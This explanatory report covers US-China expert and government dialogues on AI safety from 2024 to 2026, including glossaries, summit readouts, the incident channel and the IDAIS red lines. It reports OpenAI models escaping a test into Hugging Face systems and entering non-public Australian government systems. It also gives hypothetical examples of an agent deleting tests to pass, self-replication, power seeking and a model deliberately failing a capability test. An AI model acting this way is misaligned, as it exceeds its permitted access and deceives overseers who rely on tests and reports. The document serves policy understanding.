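# US-China expert dialogue on AI alignment, surveillance limits and explainability

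## What is an expert dialogue, and what would a shared safety norm be?

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. Since 2019, people from the two countries have met to discuss the risks of AI. Some are officials who speak for their governments. Many are researchers and former officials who speak only for themselves, and "expert dialogue" usually means their meetings. Participants on both sides hope the talks will lead to shared safety norms, which are expectations about developing and using AI that both countries follow whether or not a treaty requires it.

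Three subjects come up as candidates for such norms: the alignment of AI models with what people intend, limits on surveillance and predictive policing, and the explainability of AI decisions. They have received very unequal attention, and official talks have dealt with security risks and human control. Before Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agenda of shared testing methods and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent said after the meeting that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

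Surveillance hardly figures in any of this. It is also missing from the agenda that Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposed that autumn. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) lists misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and wider social risks such as harm to children and jobs. Alignment belongs under malfunctions. Experts from both countries have defined explainability, but it was not on Bessent's agenda.

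### The three tracks

Diplomats sort international talks into tracks. Track 1 is diplomacy between governments, which the U.S. State Department's *Formal diplomacy* describes as working through formal channels such as written documents, meetings and summits. Serving officials attend, and their agreements can commit their governments. The US-China AI Dialogue, which the two governments set up in September 2026, is a Track 1 channel.

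Even here the two sides may not produce a single text, because each government normally publishes its own summary of a meeting, called a readout, and the summaries can differ. In the announcements of the new dialogue quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese announcement kept the term "AI".

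In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials meet outside experts but attend in an unofficial capacity. They can go beyond their talking points and try out an idea before anyone has to defend it as policy. Track 2 talks include no serving officials. The participants usually know their government's position well but need not argue for it. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) makes this distinction between the tracks. Nothing said in either track binds a state, and USIP stresses that neither carries the weight of a meeting between governments.

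Governments value that distance. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, said in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that such meetings let experts explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability" about the outcome. An official who suggests a concession has already partly committed to it, but a professor can ask what a Chinese laboratory might disclose about a failed safety test without implying that Washington is offering the same in return.

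Deniability also allows contact that would otherwise be politically impossible. Peter Jones, a scholar of unofficial diplomacy, recalls in Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) that British Prime Minister John Major told Parliament that talking to the IRA would "turn my stomach". Major's government had already begun secret discussions through intermediaries.

The same article also gives the case against such talks. George Shultz, US secretary of state in the 1980s, worried that private talks would confuse other countries about the US position, and more than once had officials tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with a particular initiative. Distance from government makes these meetings safe, but it also makes their results easy for officials to ignore. Jones describes a related trade-off, the "autonomy dilemma", in which people with close ties to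 government can get a hearing for their ideas but tend to think as officials do, while independent people think more freely but have less influence.

The effect of unofficial talks is hard to measure, because most of them are confidential and ideas enter policy without a record of where they came from. Jones, who is sympathetic to Track 2 dialogue, concludes that years of such meetings probably did not cause the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. They did acquaint people on both sides with each other's concerns, and some of those people later worked on the official negotiations.

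Dialogues on AI have an additional reason to include people from outside government. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap": companies, universities and specialist groups hold much of the knowledge about frontier risks, while governments hold the power to act on it. This argument holds only if the people with that knowledge attend. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), Noelle Camp and Michael Bachman of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, found that most dialogues drew their participants from foreign policy or the military, with too few from industry and technical research. They therefore treated unofficial talks as preparation for official ones, or as a stopgap when those break down.

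### Four possible results

Talks can end in better understanding, parallel statements, a norm or a treaty, and people often mistake one for another. One principle can illustrate all four: a human, never an AI system, should decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

Talks can at least produce better understanding. Both countries might endorse "human control" but mean different things by it. Experts from CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, therefore wrote parallel glossaries. They compared their definitions rather than seeking minimal ones that both sides could accept, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow, said the comparison helped the teams identify where their perceptions of risk differ, China Daily reported.

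Their entries on "meaningful human control" of weapons show this. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American team required operators to make informed, conscious decisions, have enough information to judge whether an action is lawful, and be properly trained. The Chinese team, in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), noted that the phrase is not an official military term and took it to mean that humans confirm critical steps, such as verifying a target and approving a strike. An officer who approves each strike in two seconds, with no means of checking the target, could meet the Chinese wording but not the American one. Knowing this doesn't change either country's policy, but it keeps negotiators from mistaking a shared phrase for agreement.

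In parallel statements, each government declares the same position in its own name. The United States, France and the United Kingdom committed in 2022 to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and American officials urged China and Russia to follow. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems, as Camp and Bachman recount. An understanding between two leaders is somewhat firmer than two separate announcements, but they published no definition of control and no way to check whether the other side was keeping its word.

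A norm exists when conduct follows the principle and others come to count on it. Engineers would design command systems so that the launch decision stays with a person, officers would train for that, and each government would treat a departure by the other as a breach. This takes more detail than a summit statement contains. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic in the essay collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). If Sun is right, the two countries would have to settle which steps stay with humans. For example, they might accept software that filters false alarms out of radar data but reject software that recommends a launch.

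A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. A treaty on nuclear launch would define the systems it covers and each side's duties, and it would probably include verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the other complies. The United States and China have no such treaty on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a far-reaching treaty and describes a hypothetical path towards international governance. The first stage of that path includes a joint declaration in which the two heads of state would renounce certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

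States do not have to reach the four results in order. A treaty can create an expectation that nobody held before, and a norm can last without a treaty. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although the nuclear powers have never joined a treaty that forbids their use outright.

### Alignment, predictive policing and explanation

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. If a company tells a coding agent to make a program pass its tests and the agent deletes the tests, it has followed the instruction literally without doing what the company intended. One common remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that this method reduces safety risks but also makes a model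 more useful to whoever owns it, which complicates sharing the method with a rival.

The American glossary has no separate entry for alignment, but the idea appears under "loss of control", which the Brookings team defined as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee a system, for instance because it is misaligned. The Chinese definition is wider. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, counted a system as out of control if humans cannot effectively oversee it or if it does not operate according to their intended objectives. Read literally, Li's definition covers the agent that deleted the tests, while the American one covers it only if nobody could have stopped it.

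Predictive policing uses data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. One program might use five years of burglary reports to choose which streets to patrol tonight. Another might give each resident a risk score and put the highest scorers on a watch list. Surveillance, the systematic watching of people through cameras, phones and records, can supply the data.

Transparency means disclosing facts about a system. A police department that uses a program to score people is transparent if it tells the public that it uses the program, what data goes in and how often the forecasts are wrong. Explainability is the ability to give a person a true and usable account of why the system produced a result. If officers keep stopping a man because of his high score, the department could tell him that the score rests on two recent arrests, and he could reply that one of them was of somebody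 else with the same name. Interpretability is research into how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. A researcher might find that some of the program's computations track a person's neighbourhood, even though the developers had removed addresses from the data.

Explaining a decision to the person it affects differs from explaining a model to its engineers. The man needs reasons in plain language, about his own case, that he can dispute. A map of the model's internal signals would be no use to him. Engineers need to know how the model will behave across many cases, including untried ones, and they can learn little about that from the facts behind one score. Doing one well does not guarantee doing the other well. Researchers may understand a model fairly well while the man gets no explanation, or the department may give him fluent reasons that had no bearing on his score.

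The American team's definition of explainability requires evidence or reasons that users, developers and auditors can understand and that reflect the process that generated the output. The Tsinghua CISS team asked for clear and meaningful reasons that enable people to understand and trust a system's conclusions, but did not distinguish between audiences. The teams differed more on transparency, because the Chinese team added that transparency must not harm national interests or those of any stakeholder. A security agency could rely on that clause to withhold almost everything about a surveillance system. The American definition contains no such exception, though American law has its own secrecy rules.

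### Why these two countries

Sun argues that no framework for governing AI can work without both the United States and China. If only one of them restrains its developers, much of frontier development stays outside the rules, and the restrained companies will complain that they are losing ground to rivals. Xiao writes that when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in 2026, people in Silicon Valley were shocked at how close Chinese models had come to American ones. Other countries have a stake too. Edelman, speaking to Brookings at a United Nations conference in Geneva, described poorer states that feel they are given AI rules they have no part in writing.

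The leading developers in the two countries differ mainly in how they release their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models (the numbers a model learns in training) on servers they control, and sell access to the models. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai became known for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. However, some American companies also publish weights, and some Chinese companies keep models closed.

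The difference between open and closed models still matters for safety. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, fix faults or withdraw the model. Once an open-weight model is released, its developer cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Openness also has advantages, because outsiders can study the model and use it in an emergency. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and got into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to Xiao, an open model from Z.ai helped to contain it. A norm that suits one kind of release may therefore fit the other badly. For example, a promise to withdraw a dangerous model means very little after thousands of people have downloaded it.

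## What have the two governments discussed and agreed since 2024?

Official talks on AI grew out of a promise Biden and Xi made when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The two governments described the promise differently. In the American readout, both leaders affirmed the need to "improve AI safety through U.S.-China government talks". The Chinese readout listed AI alongside counter-narcotics and other issues on which the governments would cooperate through existing or new channels. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, compared the two texts, called the result modest and said the form and substance of the talks were unclear. It also warned that Chinese ministries were pushing different approaches to AI and advised Washington to keep track of them. Six months after the Woodside meeting, Beijing had to choose which ministries to send to the talks.

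### Geneva, May 2024

The two governments held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, with the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator in supporting roles.

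Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, infers from this that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks, while Beijing saw the meeting more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as climate talks had done. The Chinese officials who would have been best placed to answer technical questions, such as how a Chinese laboratory would shut down a model that had copied itself to outside computers, were not leading the talks. The diplomats who led them could count a civil meeting as a success in itself.

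*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four participants who said the large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Americans wanted to discuss runaway AI, meaning systems that people can no longer direct or stop, but they soon lost those hopes because the Chinese side dismissed the worry as academic. The participants were anonymous and were recalling the talks two years later, but their accounts fit what Geopolitechs reports about the delegations.

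Each side also brought a complaint. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Their readout gave no details, but according to Geopolitechs, they probably meant surveillance technology, disinformation and human rights. If so, this accusation in Geneva is the closest the official talks have come to discussing surveillance. No later announcement mentions the subject. The Chinese delegation objected strongly to American restrictions on China's AI industry, including export controls on chips. Neither complaint concerned a danger the two countries shared. Each government wanted the other to give up something it considered necessary for its own security, which one day of talks was unlikely to achieve.

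The two governments also disagreed about who should write the rules for AI. China wanted the United Nations to play the central role, so that rules and standards would rest on broad agreement among states rather than the wishes of a few. The United States did not endorse this and avoided words like "rules" and "standards". It spoke instead of building a "global consensus", which commits a government to less.

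The Geneva meeting produced no joint statement, shared project or framework for rules. The two sides clearly agreed only that AI brings large opportunities and serious risks and needs some form of global governance. Each government published its own readout. The Americans called the discussions "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". In diplomatic language, "candid" usually means open disagreement. The Americans described open channels on AI risk as part of "responsibly managing competition", while the Chinese stressed carrying out what the two leaders had agreed near San Francisco. Geopolitechs still considers the meeting a meaningful step given how tense relations were, which is fair as a judgement of the atmosphere.

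### Lima, November 2024, and the gap that followed

On 27 and 28 August 2024, US National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, in Beijing. The Chinese press release, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), included a promise to arrange a second round of government talks on AI. In the same release, Wang told the United States to stop its "economic and technological suppression" of China. The second round had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

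At a regional summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi made the most specific commitment of the period, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries had confirmed the point at leader level and in formal political language.

Although their officials had agreed on little in Geneva, the leaders could agree on this partly because the subject was narrow and neither government had to concede anything on chips, surveillance or its own companies. Neither had said it wanted to let a machine launch its missiles, so both probably gave up little by promising not to. The promise covers only nuclear weapons and, as noted above, does not define control or include a way to check compliance.

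Trump returned to office in January 2025. According to Geopolitechs, many people expected the new administration to restart a safety dialogue, but the administration was lukewarm, and dealings between the two countries over AI centred on chip exports and access to computing power. An American president and Xi next agreed on something about AI eighteen months after the Lima summit.

### Beijing, May 2026

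The capabilities of American models helped to change the administration's mind. Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in April 2026, and in May Treasury Secretary Bessent described it on CNBC as a "step function jump", meaning a sudden rise in ability. He expected similar jumps from the next models of OpenAI and Google. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported that warnings about payment systems had helped to draw Bessent into the subject. Advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would leave them unable to send money. This fear may also explain why the Treasury took over a dialogue that the National Security Council and the State Department had led in 2024.

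Trump travelled to Beijing in mid-May, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. During the summit, Bessent said that the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Reuters). Two rivals can want this without trusting each other, because a criminal gang could use such a model to shut down hospitals in Shanghai as easily as in Chicago.

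Bessent said that Beijing wanted to talk about guardrails because the United States led in AI, and that keeping this lead was "of utmost importance." Trump was less sure that guardrails were possible. In a Fox News interview that Geopolitechs transcribed, he said that "we want to have some guardrails" but that competitors find it hard to agree on them: "It does not really work that way too much."

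The formal announcement of a dialogue on AI came from China. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told a reporter that the two leaders had agreed to hold one between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, dated 17 May, described a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and announced that Xi would come to Washington in the autumn. Geopolitechs observed shortly after the visit that the White House had not formally announced any dialogue on AI.

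The two governments also gave different reasons for talking. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development, improving its governance and serving the "common welfare of the international community", while Bessent spoke of keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands. Guo did not mention non-state actors, best practices or guardrails, so China had not publicly endorsed the protocol Bessent described in May.

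### The July break-in and the New York talks

The Hugging Face break-in described above, which happened in July 2026, gave the talks a concrete subject. It cannot have restarted them, because the two leaders had already agreed to them in May. Hugging Face is an American company, and OpenAI could explain what had happened. If OpenAI's software had broken into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would have had to work out whether it was a failed test or an American attack. A similar incident had already affected a friendly government. In June, an OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation exercise got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

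Tsinghua CISS cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason sustained communication had become more important. The same commentary criticised the lack of a clear Chinese agenda for the renewed dialogue, which left the United States to shape many of the proposed items. This complaint is unusual for a leading Chinese university, but it is consistent with the official texts, in which nearly every specific proposal since May has come from an American official.

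Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning the first session for September. According to Quartz's (2026) summary of that report, Bessent would lead the American delegation, and the dates, participants and agenda were still open. The session would be the two governments' first dialogue on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

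According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington wanted to talk because the Trump administration feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. Bessent makes the same claim about China, that it agreed to talk because it was losing. The dates weaken the Chinese explanation of how the talks began, because the two governments agreed to hold them two months before the partnerships were formed. Bessent's explanation is hard to test because Chinese officials have not said publicly what persuaded them.

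The session took place in New York on 20 September, as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations between the two countries. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges. Four days later, Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson He Yadong said the negotiators had reached "multiple points of consensus" on trade subjects, including tariff cuts and new councils for trade and investment, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). About AI, the spokesperson said only that the two sides had held their first dialogue under the trade mechanism.

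The American account was more detailed. The United States was proposing a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Before the summit, China had not publicly said what it thought of the proposal.

In Geneva in 2024, diplomats and security officials met to discuss only AI, but in 2026 AI was one item in a negotiation about tariffs. This has advantages, because the trade talks meet often and ministers pay attention to them, but a dispute over soybeans or chips could now delay talks about runaway models. It is also unclear which Chinese ministry is responsible. The Foreign Ministry announced the dialogue in May, but the Commerce Ministry reported on its first session and said that follow-up work would continue under the trade mechanism.

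### Washington, September 2026

Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the firmest official texts on AI so far. The White House published its fact sheet late that Friday, and the State Council published the Chinese text on Saturday. Both describe the dialogue and the incident channel in three short sentences that match almost phrase for phrase, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

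| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

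The two governments' readouts after Geneva and after the May summit differed so much that they could have seemed to describe different meetings. These sentences record the same decisions in the same order, which suggests that negotiators had settled the wording beforehand. China had also now publicly accepted the incident channel that the Americans proposed in New York.

The remaining differences are small. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the dialogue and the channel, but not the agreement on the term "super intelligence" that appears in the White House text. Trump prefers that name for AI because he dislikes the usual term, so the White House probably did not intend to change the scope of the agreement. The term could still cause confusion about what the agreement covers. If a face recognition system wrongly flagged thousands of travellers at a border,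 most people would call it an AI incident, but few would call it a super intelligence incident.

The American wording, "by November", would allow an exchange in October, unlike the Chinese wording, "in November". The word "next" also shows that both governments counted the New York session as the first exchange.

Neither text describes how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what the two sides would tell each other. Some people had compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, but in September the two governments had only agreed to establish it.

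The leaders still sounded far apart. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control. It described the visit as having more pomp than substance. The Straits Times reported that Trump had agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he feared losing the American lead. An alert system fits that preference because governments would report accidents, but companies would not have to build their models differently.

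### Bessent's November speech

On 10 November, Bessent gave the most detailed official description of the dialogue, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The Treasury released the text as prepared for delivery, and Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarised it. Bessent said the dialogue aimed to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. The governments expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. They would also set up a direct channel so that either country could promptly alert the other to a serious incident involving its models.

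Testing before release is the item closest to alignment. A tester might give an agent a task that it could finish more quickly by breaking its rules, and watch what it does. If the two governments compared how they run such tests, each would learn how the other recognises a misbehaving model, although a test can't correct the faults it finds. The term "best practices" demands little, since an official could satisfy it by presenting a method that the ministry had already published.

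It is not clear that China accepted all of this agenda. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither checks on models before release nor human authority over important decisions. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), Xinhua's report on the speech, included both aims but left out testing, human judgement and the alert channel. It also changed the "superintelligence" dialogue back to one on "artificial intelligence". The report is a short news story about a gala dinner, so the omission does not prove that Beijing objected. Still, the September text is the only public evidence of what China has agreed to do, and it mentions an exchange of views and an incident channel but no work on testing.

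Bessent was cautious about the talks. In prepared remarks quoted by The Straits Times, he said the United States and China "should harbor no illusions" about their differences and that their approaches to each challenge would not always converge.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi met for the third time that year, in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting leaders from around the Pacific. The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control".

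The sentence on AI records what Xi said the two sides should do and includes no reply from Trump. The same readout presents another item as a joint decision, stating that the two sides "agreed to map out an action plan" for their relationship. The readout does not mention military use, the dialogue or the incident channel.

Bessent, back in Washington, told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had gone much further and agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Bessent's wording shifted during the interview, as AsiaOne quoted it. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and, in the same sentence, that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Bessent later said the agreement was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

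These are different rules. For example, a warship's software might be able to shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor can react. Firing an interceptor is a military decision, so the first wording would require a person to take part. Under the other two, the ship could probably fire on its own, because defending itself against one missile is not a major operation. Both countries' navies would want to know which rule their leaders had accepted. "Involved" is also as ambiguous as "human control" was in the two glossaries.

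Both accounts could be accurate, because Xi's general statement that AI should stay under human control covers military decisions, and he may have told Trump something more specific in private. If he did, his promise would extend the one made in Lima from the launch of nuclear weapons to every large use of force. But Beijing has not published such a promise. If a Chinese drone fleet attacked without a human decision, Washington could cite an American official's memory of a conversation, but Beijing could reply that it had never agreed to those words. A short matching sentence in both readouts, like the ones from September, would have prevented such a dispute.

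Bessent said that rivalry would not affect the military agreement, but in the same interview he called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Earlier that week, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

### Did the promised November exchange take place?

The governments had promised another exchange by or in November, but there is no confirmation that it took place. On 17 November, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes reported that they had not announced a separate date for it. Bessent had said in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, which may mean that Washington counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange. The Chinese readout does not describe it that way. Officials may also have met quietly on the sidelines of the summit, or the session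 may have been postponed. Bessent's comments after returning from Shenzhen, reported by AsiaOne, do not clarify which of these happened.

Both governments agreed in September to establish the incident channel, but in November Bessent described it as still being set up. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert.

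Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami. AsiaOne expects them to discuss import duties and the future of their tariff truce.

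## What have researchers and former officials achieved outside government?

Researchers and former officials have met more regularly than the two governments. Their longest-running dialogue on AI began more than four years before the Geneva talks and held three rounds between February 2025 and June 2026, when the governments held no dialogue on AI. These unofficial meetings have produced glossaries, war games and joint statements, but it is much harder to show that they changed what officials did.

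### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's CISS have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. The idea came out of a session on AI at the World Peace Forum, which Tsinghua hosted that July. After the session, Brookings staff asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, whether the two institutions could hold regular talks, as Xiao Qian recalled in *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a Brookings webinar with members of both teams.

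Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, said people in Washington and Beijing were then talking about an AI arms race. Each country might build up its military AI because the other was, and they could end up in a conflict neither wanted. Meserole also believed that norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had begun between two rivals and then reached other countries, and that AI norms might spread the same way.

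Colin Kahl, under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, later led the American team. The Chinese team drew on a pool of nearly 30 experts, who also met among themselves, according to Xiao. Two private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the meetings, according to Brookings. The teams met in neutral countries, and online during the pandemic. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds, Xiao and colleagues report.

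The teams published nothing about the dialogue for the first few years, which Meserole thought helped people speak freely. Before the early rounds, the teams exchanged memos on how they understood the technology. Meserole considered the memos on how AI systems fail the most useful. For example, American commanders might believe that Chinese engineers don't know their targeting software can mistake a civilian truck for a missile launcher. They would then expect China to deploy the software early, and might rush their own into service before they finish testing it. A memo showing that Chinese experts understand the fault would weaken that reason to hurry, although it couldn't show that the Chinese military will wait.

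The teams also worked through imagined crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war games at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, wrote many of them. The early ones were short hypotheticals about AI-made disinformation, the links between AI and nuclear use, and the accidental use of AI-enabled weapons. Later, when the teams could meet in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. Schneider wrote the accidents so that nobody could tell which country had caused them. Because the players had no country to defend, they could discuss what they would need to know before deciding whether a strike was deliberate.

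The Americans wrote some of the scenarios and the Chinese wrote others. Schneider found that the differences between them showed which dangers each team feared most. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar who played in the games, said nearly everyone kept returning to the need for a human in the loop. Lu also came away thinking that AI gives commanders better information faster but adds uncertainties that could escalate a conflict.

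The glossary described earlier followed a nuclear precedent. Xiao said the five recognised nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussions. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams began in Munich in February 2024 with six military terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". In Munich a year later, they proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each team defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

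In the spring of 2024, Brookings listed what the two teams had agreed on. AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war, especially the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain. These weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and humans should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Only the nuclear principle later appeared in an agreement between the two presidents.

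The teams made less progress elsewhere. They discussed confidence-building measures, practical steps that reassure a rival, such as giving notice of a test. Xiao said that falling trust and fierce technological competition had made such measures more uncertain and that the dialogue's progress had been "to some degree limited". Schneider observed that the United States had already published policies on military AI, while the teams were still waiting for comparable public documents from China. In 2026, after seven years of the dialogue, Ryan Hass of Brookings called its progress "very jagged", with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing before a later one moved things forward.

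### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) centre on computer scientists rather than security specialists. The first meeting's conveners were Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. According to the series' own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from AI companies, organises the meetings. Scientists from outside the US and China also attend, including some from Britain and Canada.

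Unlike the Brookings and Tsinghua teams, which recorded where their definitions differed, the IDAIS scientists sign a common text. They signed the first in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) announced it just before the first international AI safety summit. The scientists asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes their call for red lines that, if crossed, would lead to the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies. Developers would have to convince regulators, during training and again before release, that their most advanced models would not cross those lines.

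#### The Beijing red lines

At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

The line on replication and improvement rules out any system that could copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. It covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. An agent that rented a server and installed itself there would cross the line. It is less clear whether an agent that trains its own successor after a manager clicks "approve" would cross it, because the scientists required human assistance as well as approval but did not say how much.

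The line on power seeking forbids a system from "unduly" increasing its power and influence. An AI purchasing agent could probably ask for a larger budget without crossing that line, but it would probably cross it by collecting administrators' passwords it doesn't need. The scientists did not define "unduly", so most cases in between would be open to argument.

The line on weapons concerns misuse by people. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. To apply this line, testers would have to compare what people can do with and without the model.

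The scientists wrote that no system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The last line, which supports the other four, is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross them. For example, a model that deliberately failed a test of its hacking skills would make the test useless.

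The scientists also proposed a way to enforce the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above a set level of computing power or capability. Companies could sell to global markets only if an international audit found that their country's regulations met a global standard. Developers would have to prove that their models were safe.

The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid AI systems from having these abilities, even if they never use them. A model that could hack into a bank and steal money but always refused to would still violate the line on cyberattacks. This is much stricter than a rule about behaviour, and it would be hard for a company to comply while selling a highly capable coding model.

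#### Venice, Shanghai and London

In Venice in September 2024, the scientists called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that everyone benefits from it and no country can supply enough of it alone. They asked for international agreements on emergencies, safety guarantees from developers, and research into ways of checking the claims that companies and states make. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines like those from the Beijing meeting. An international body would coordinate the work and could later set standards.

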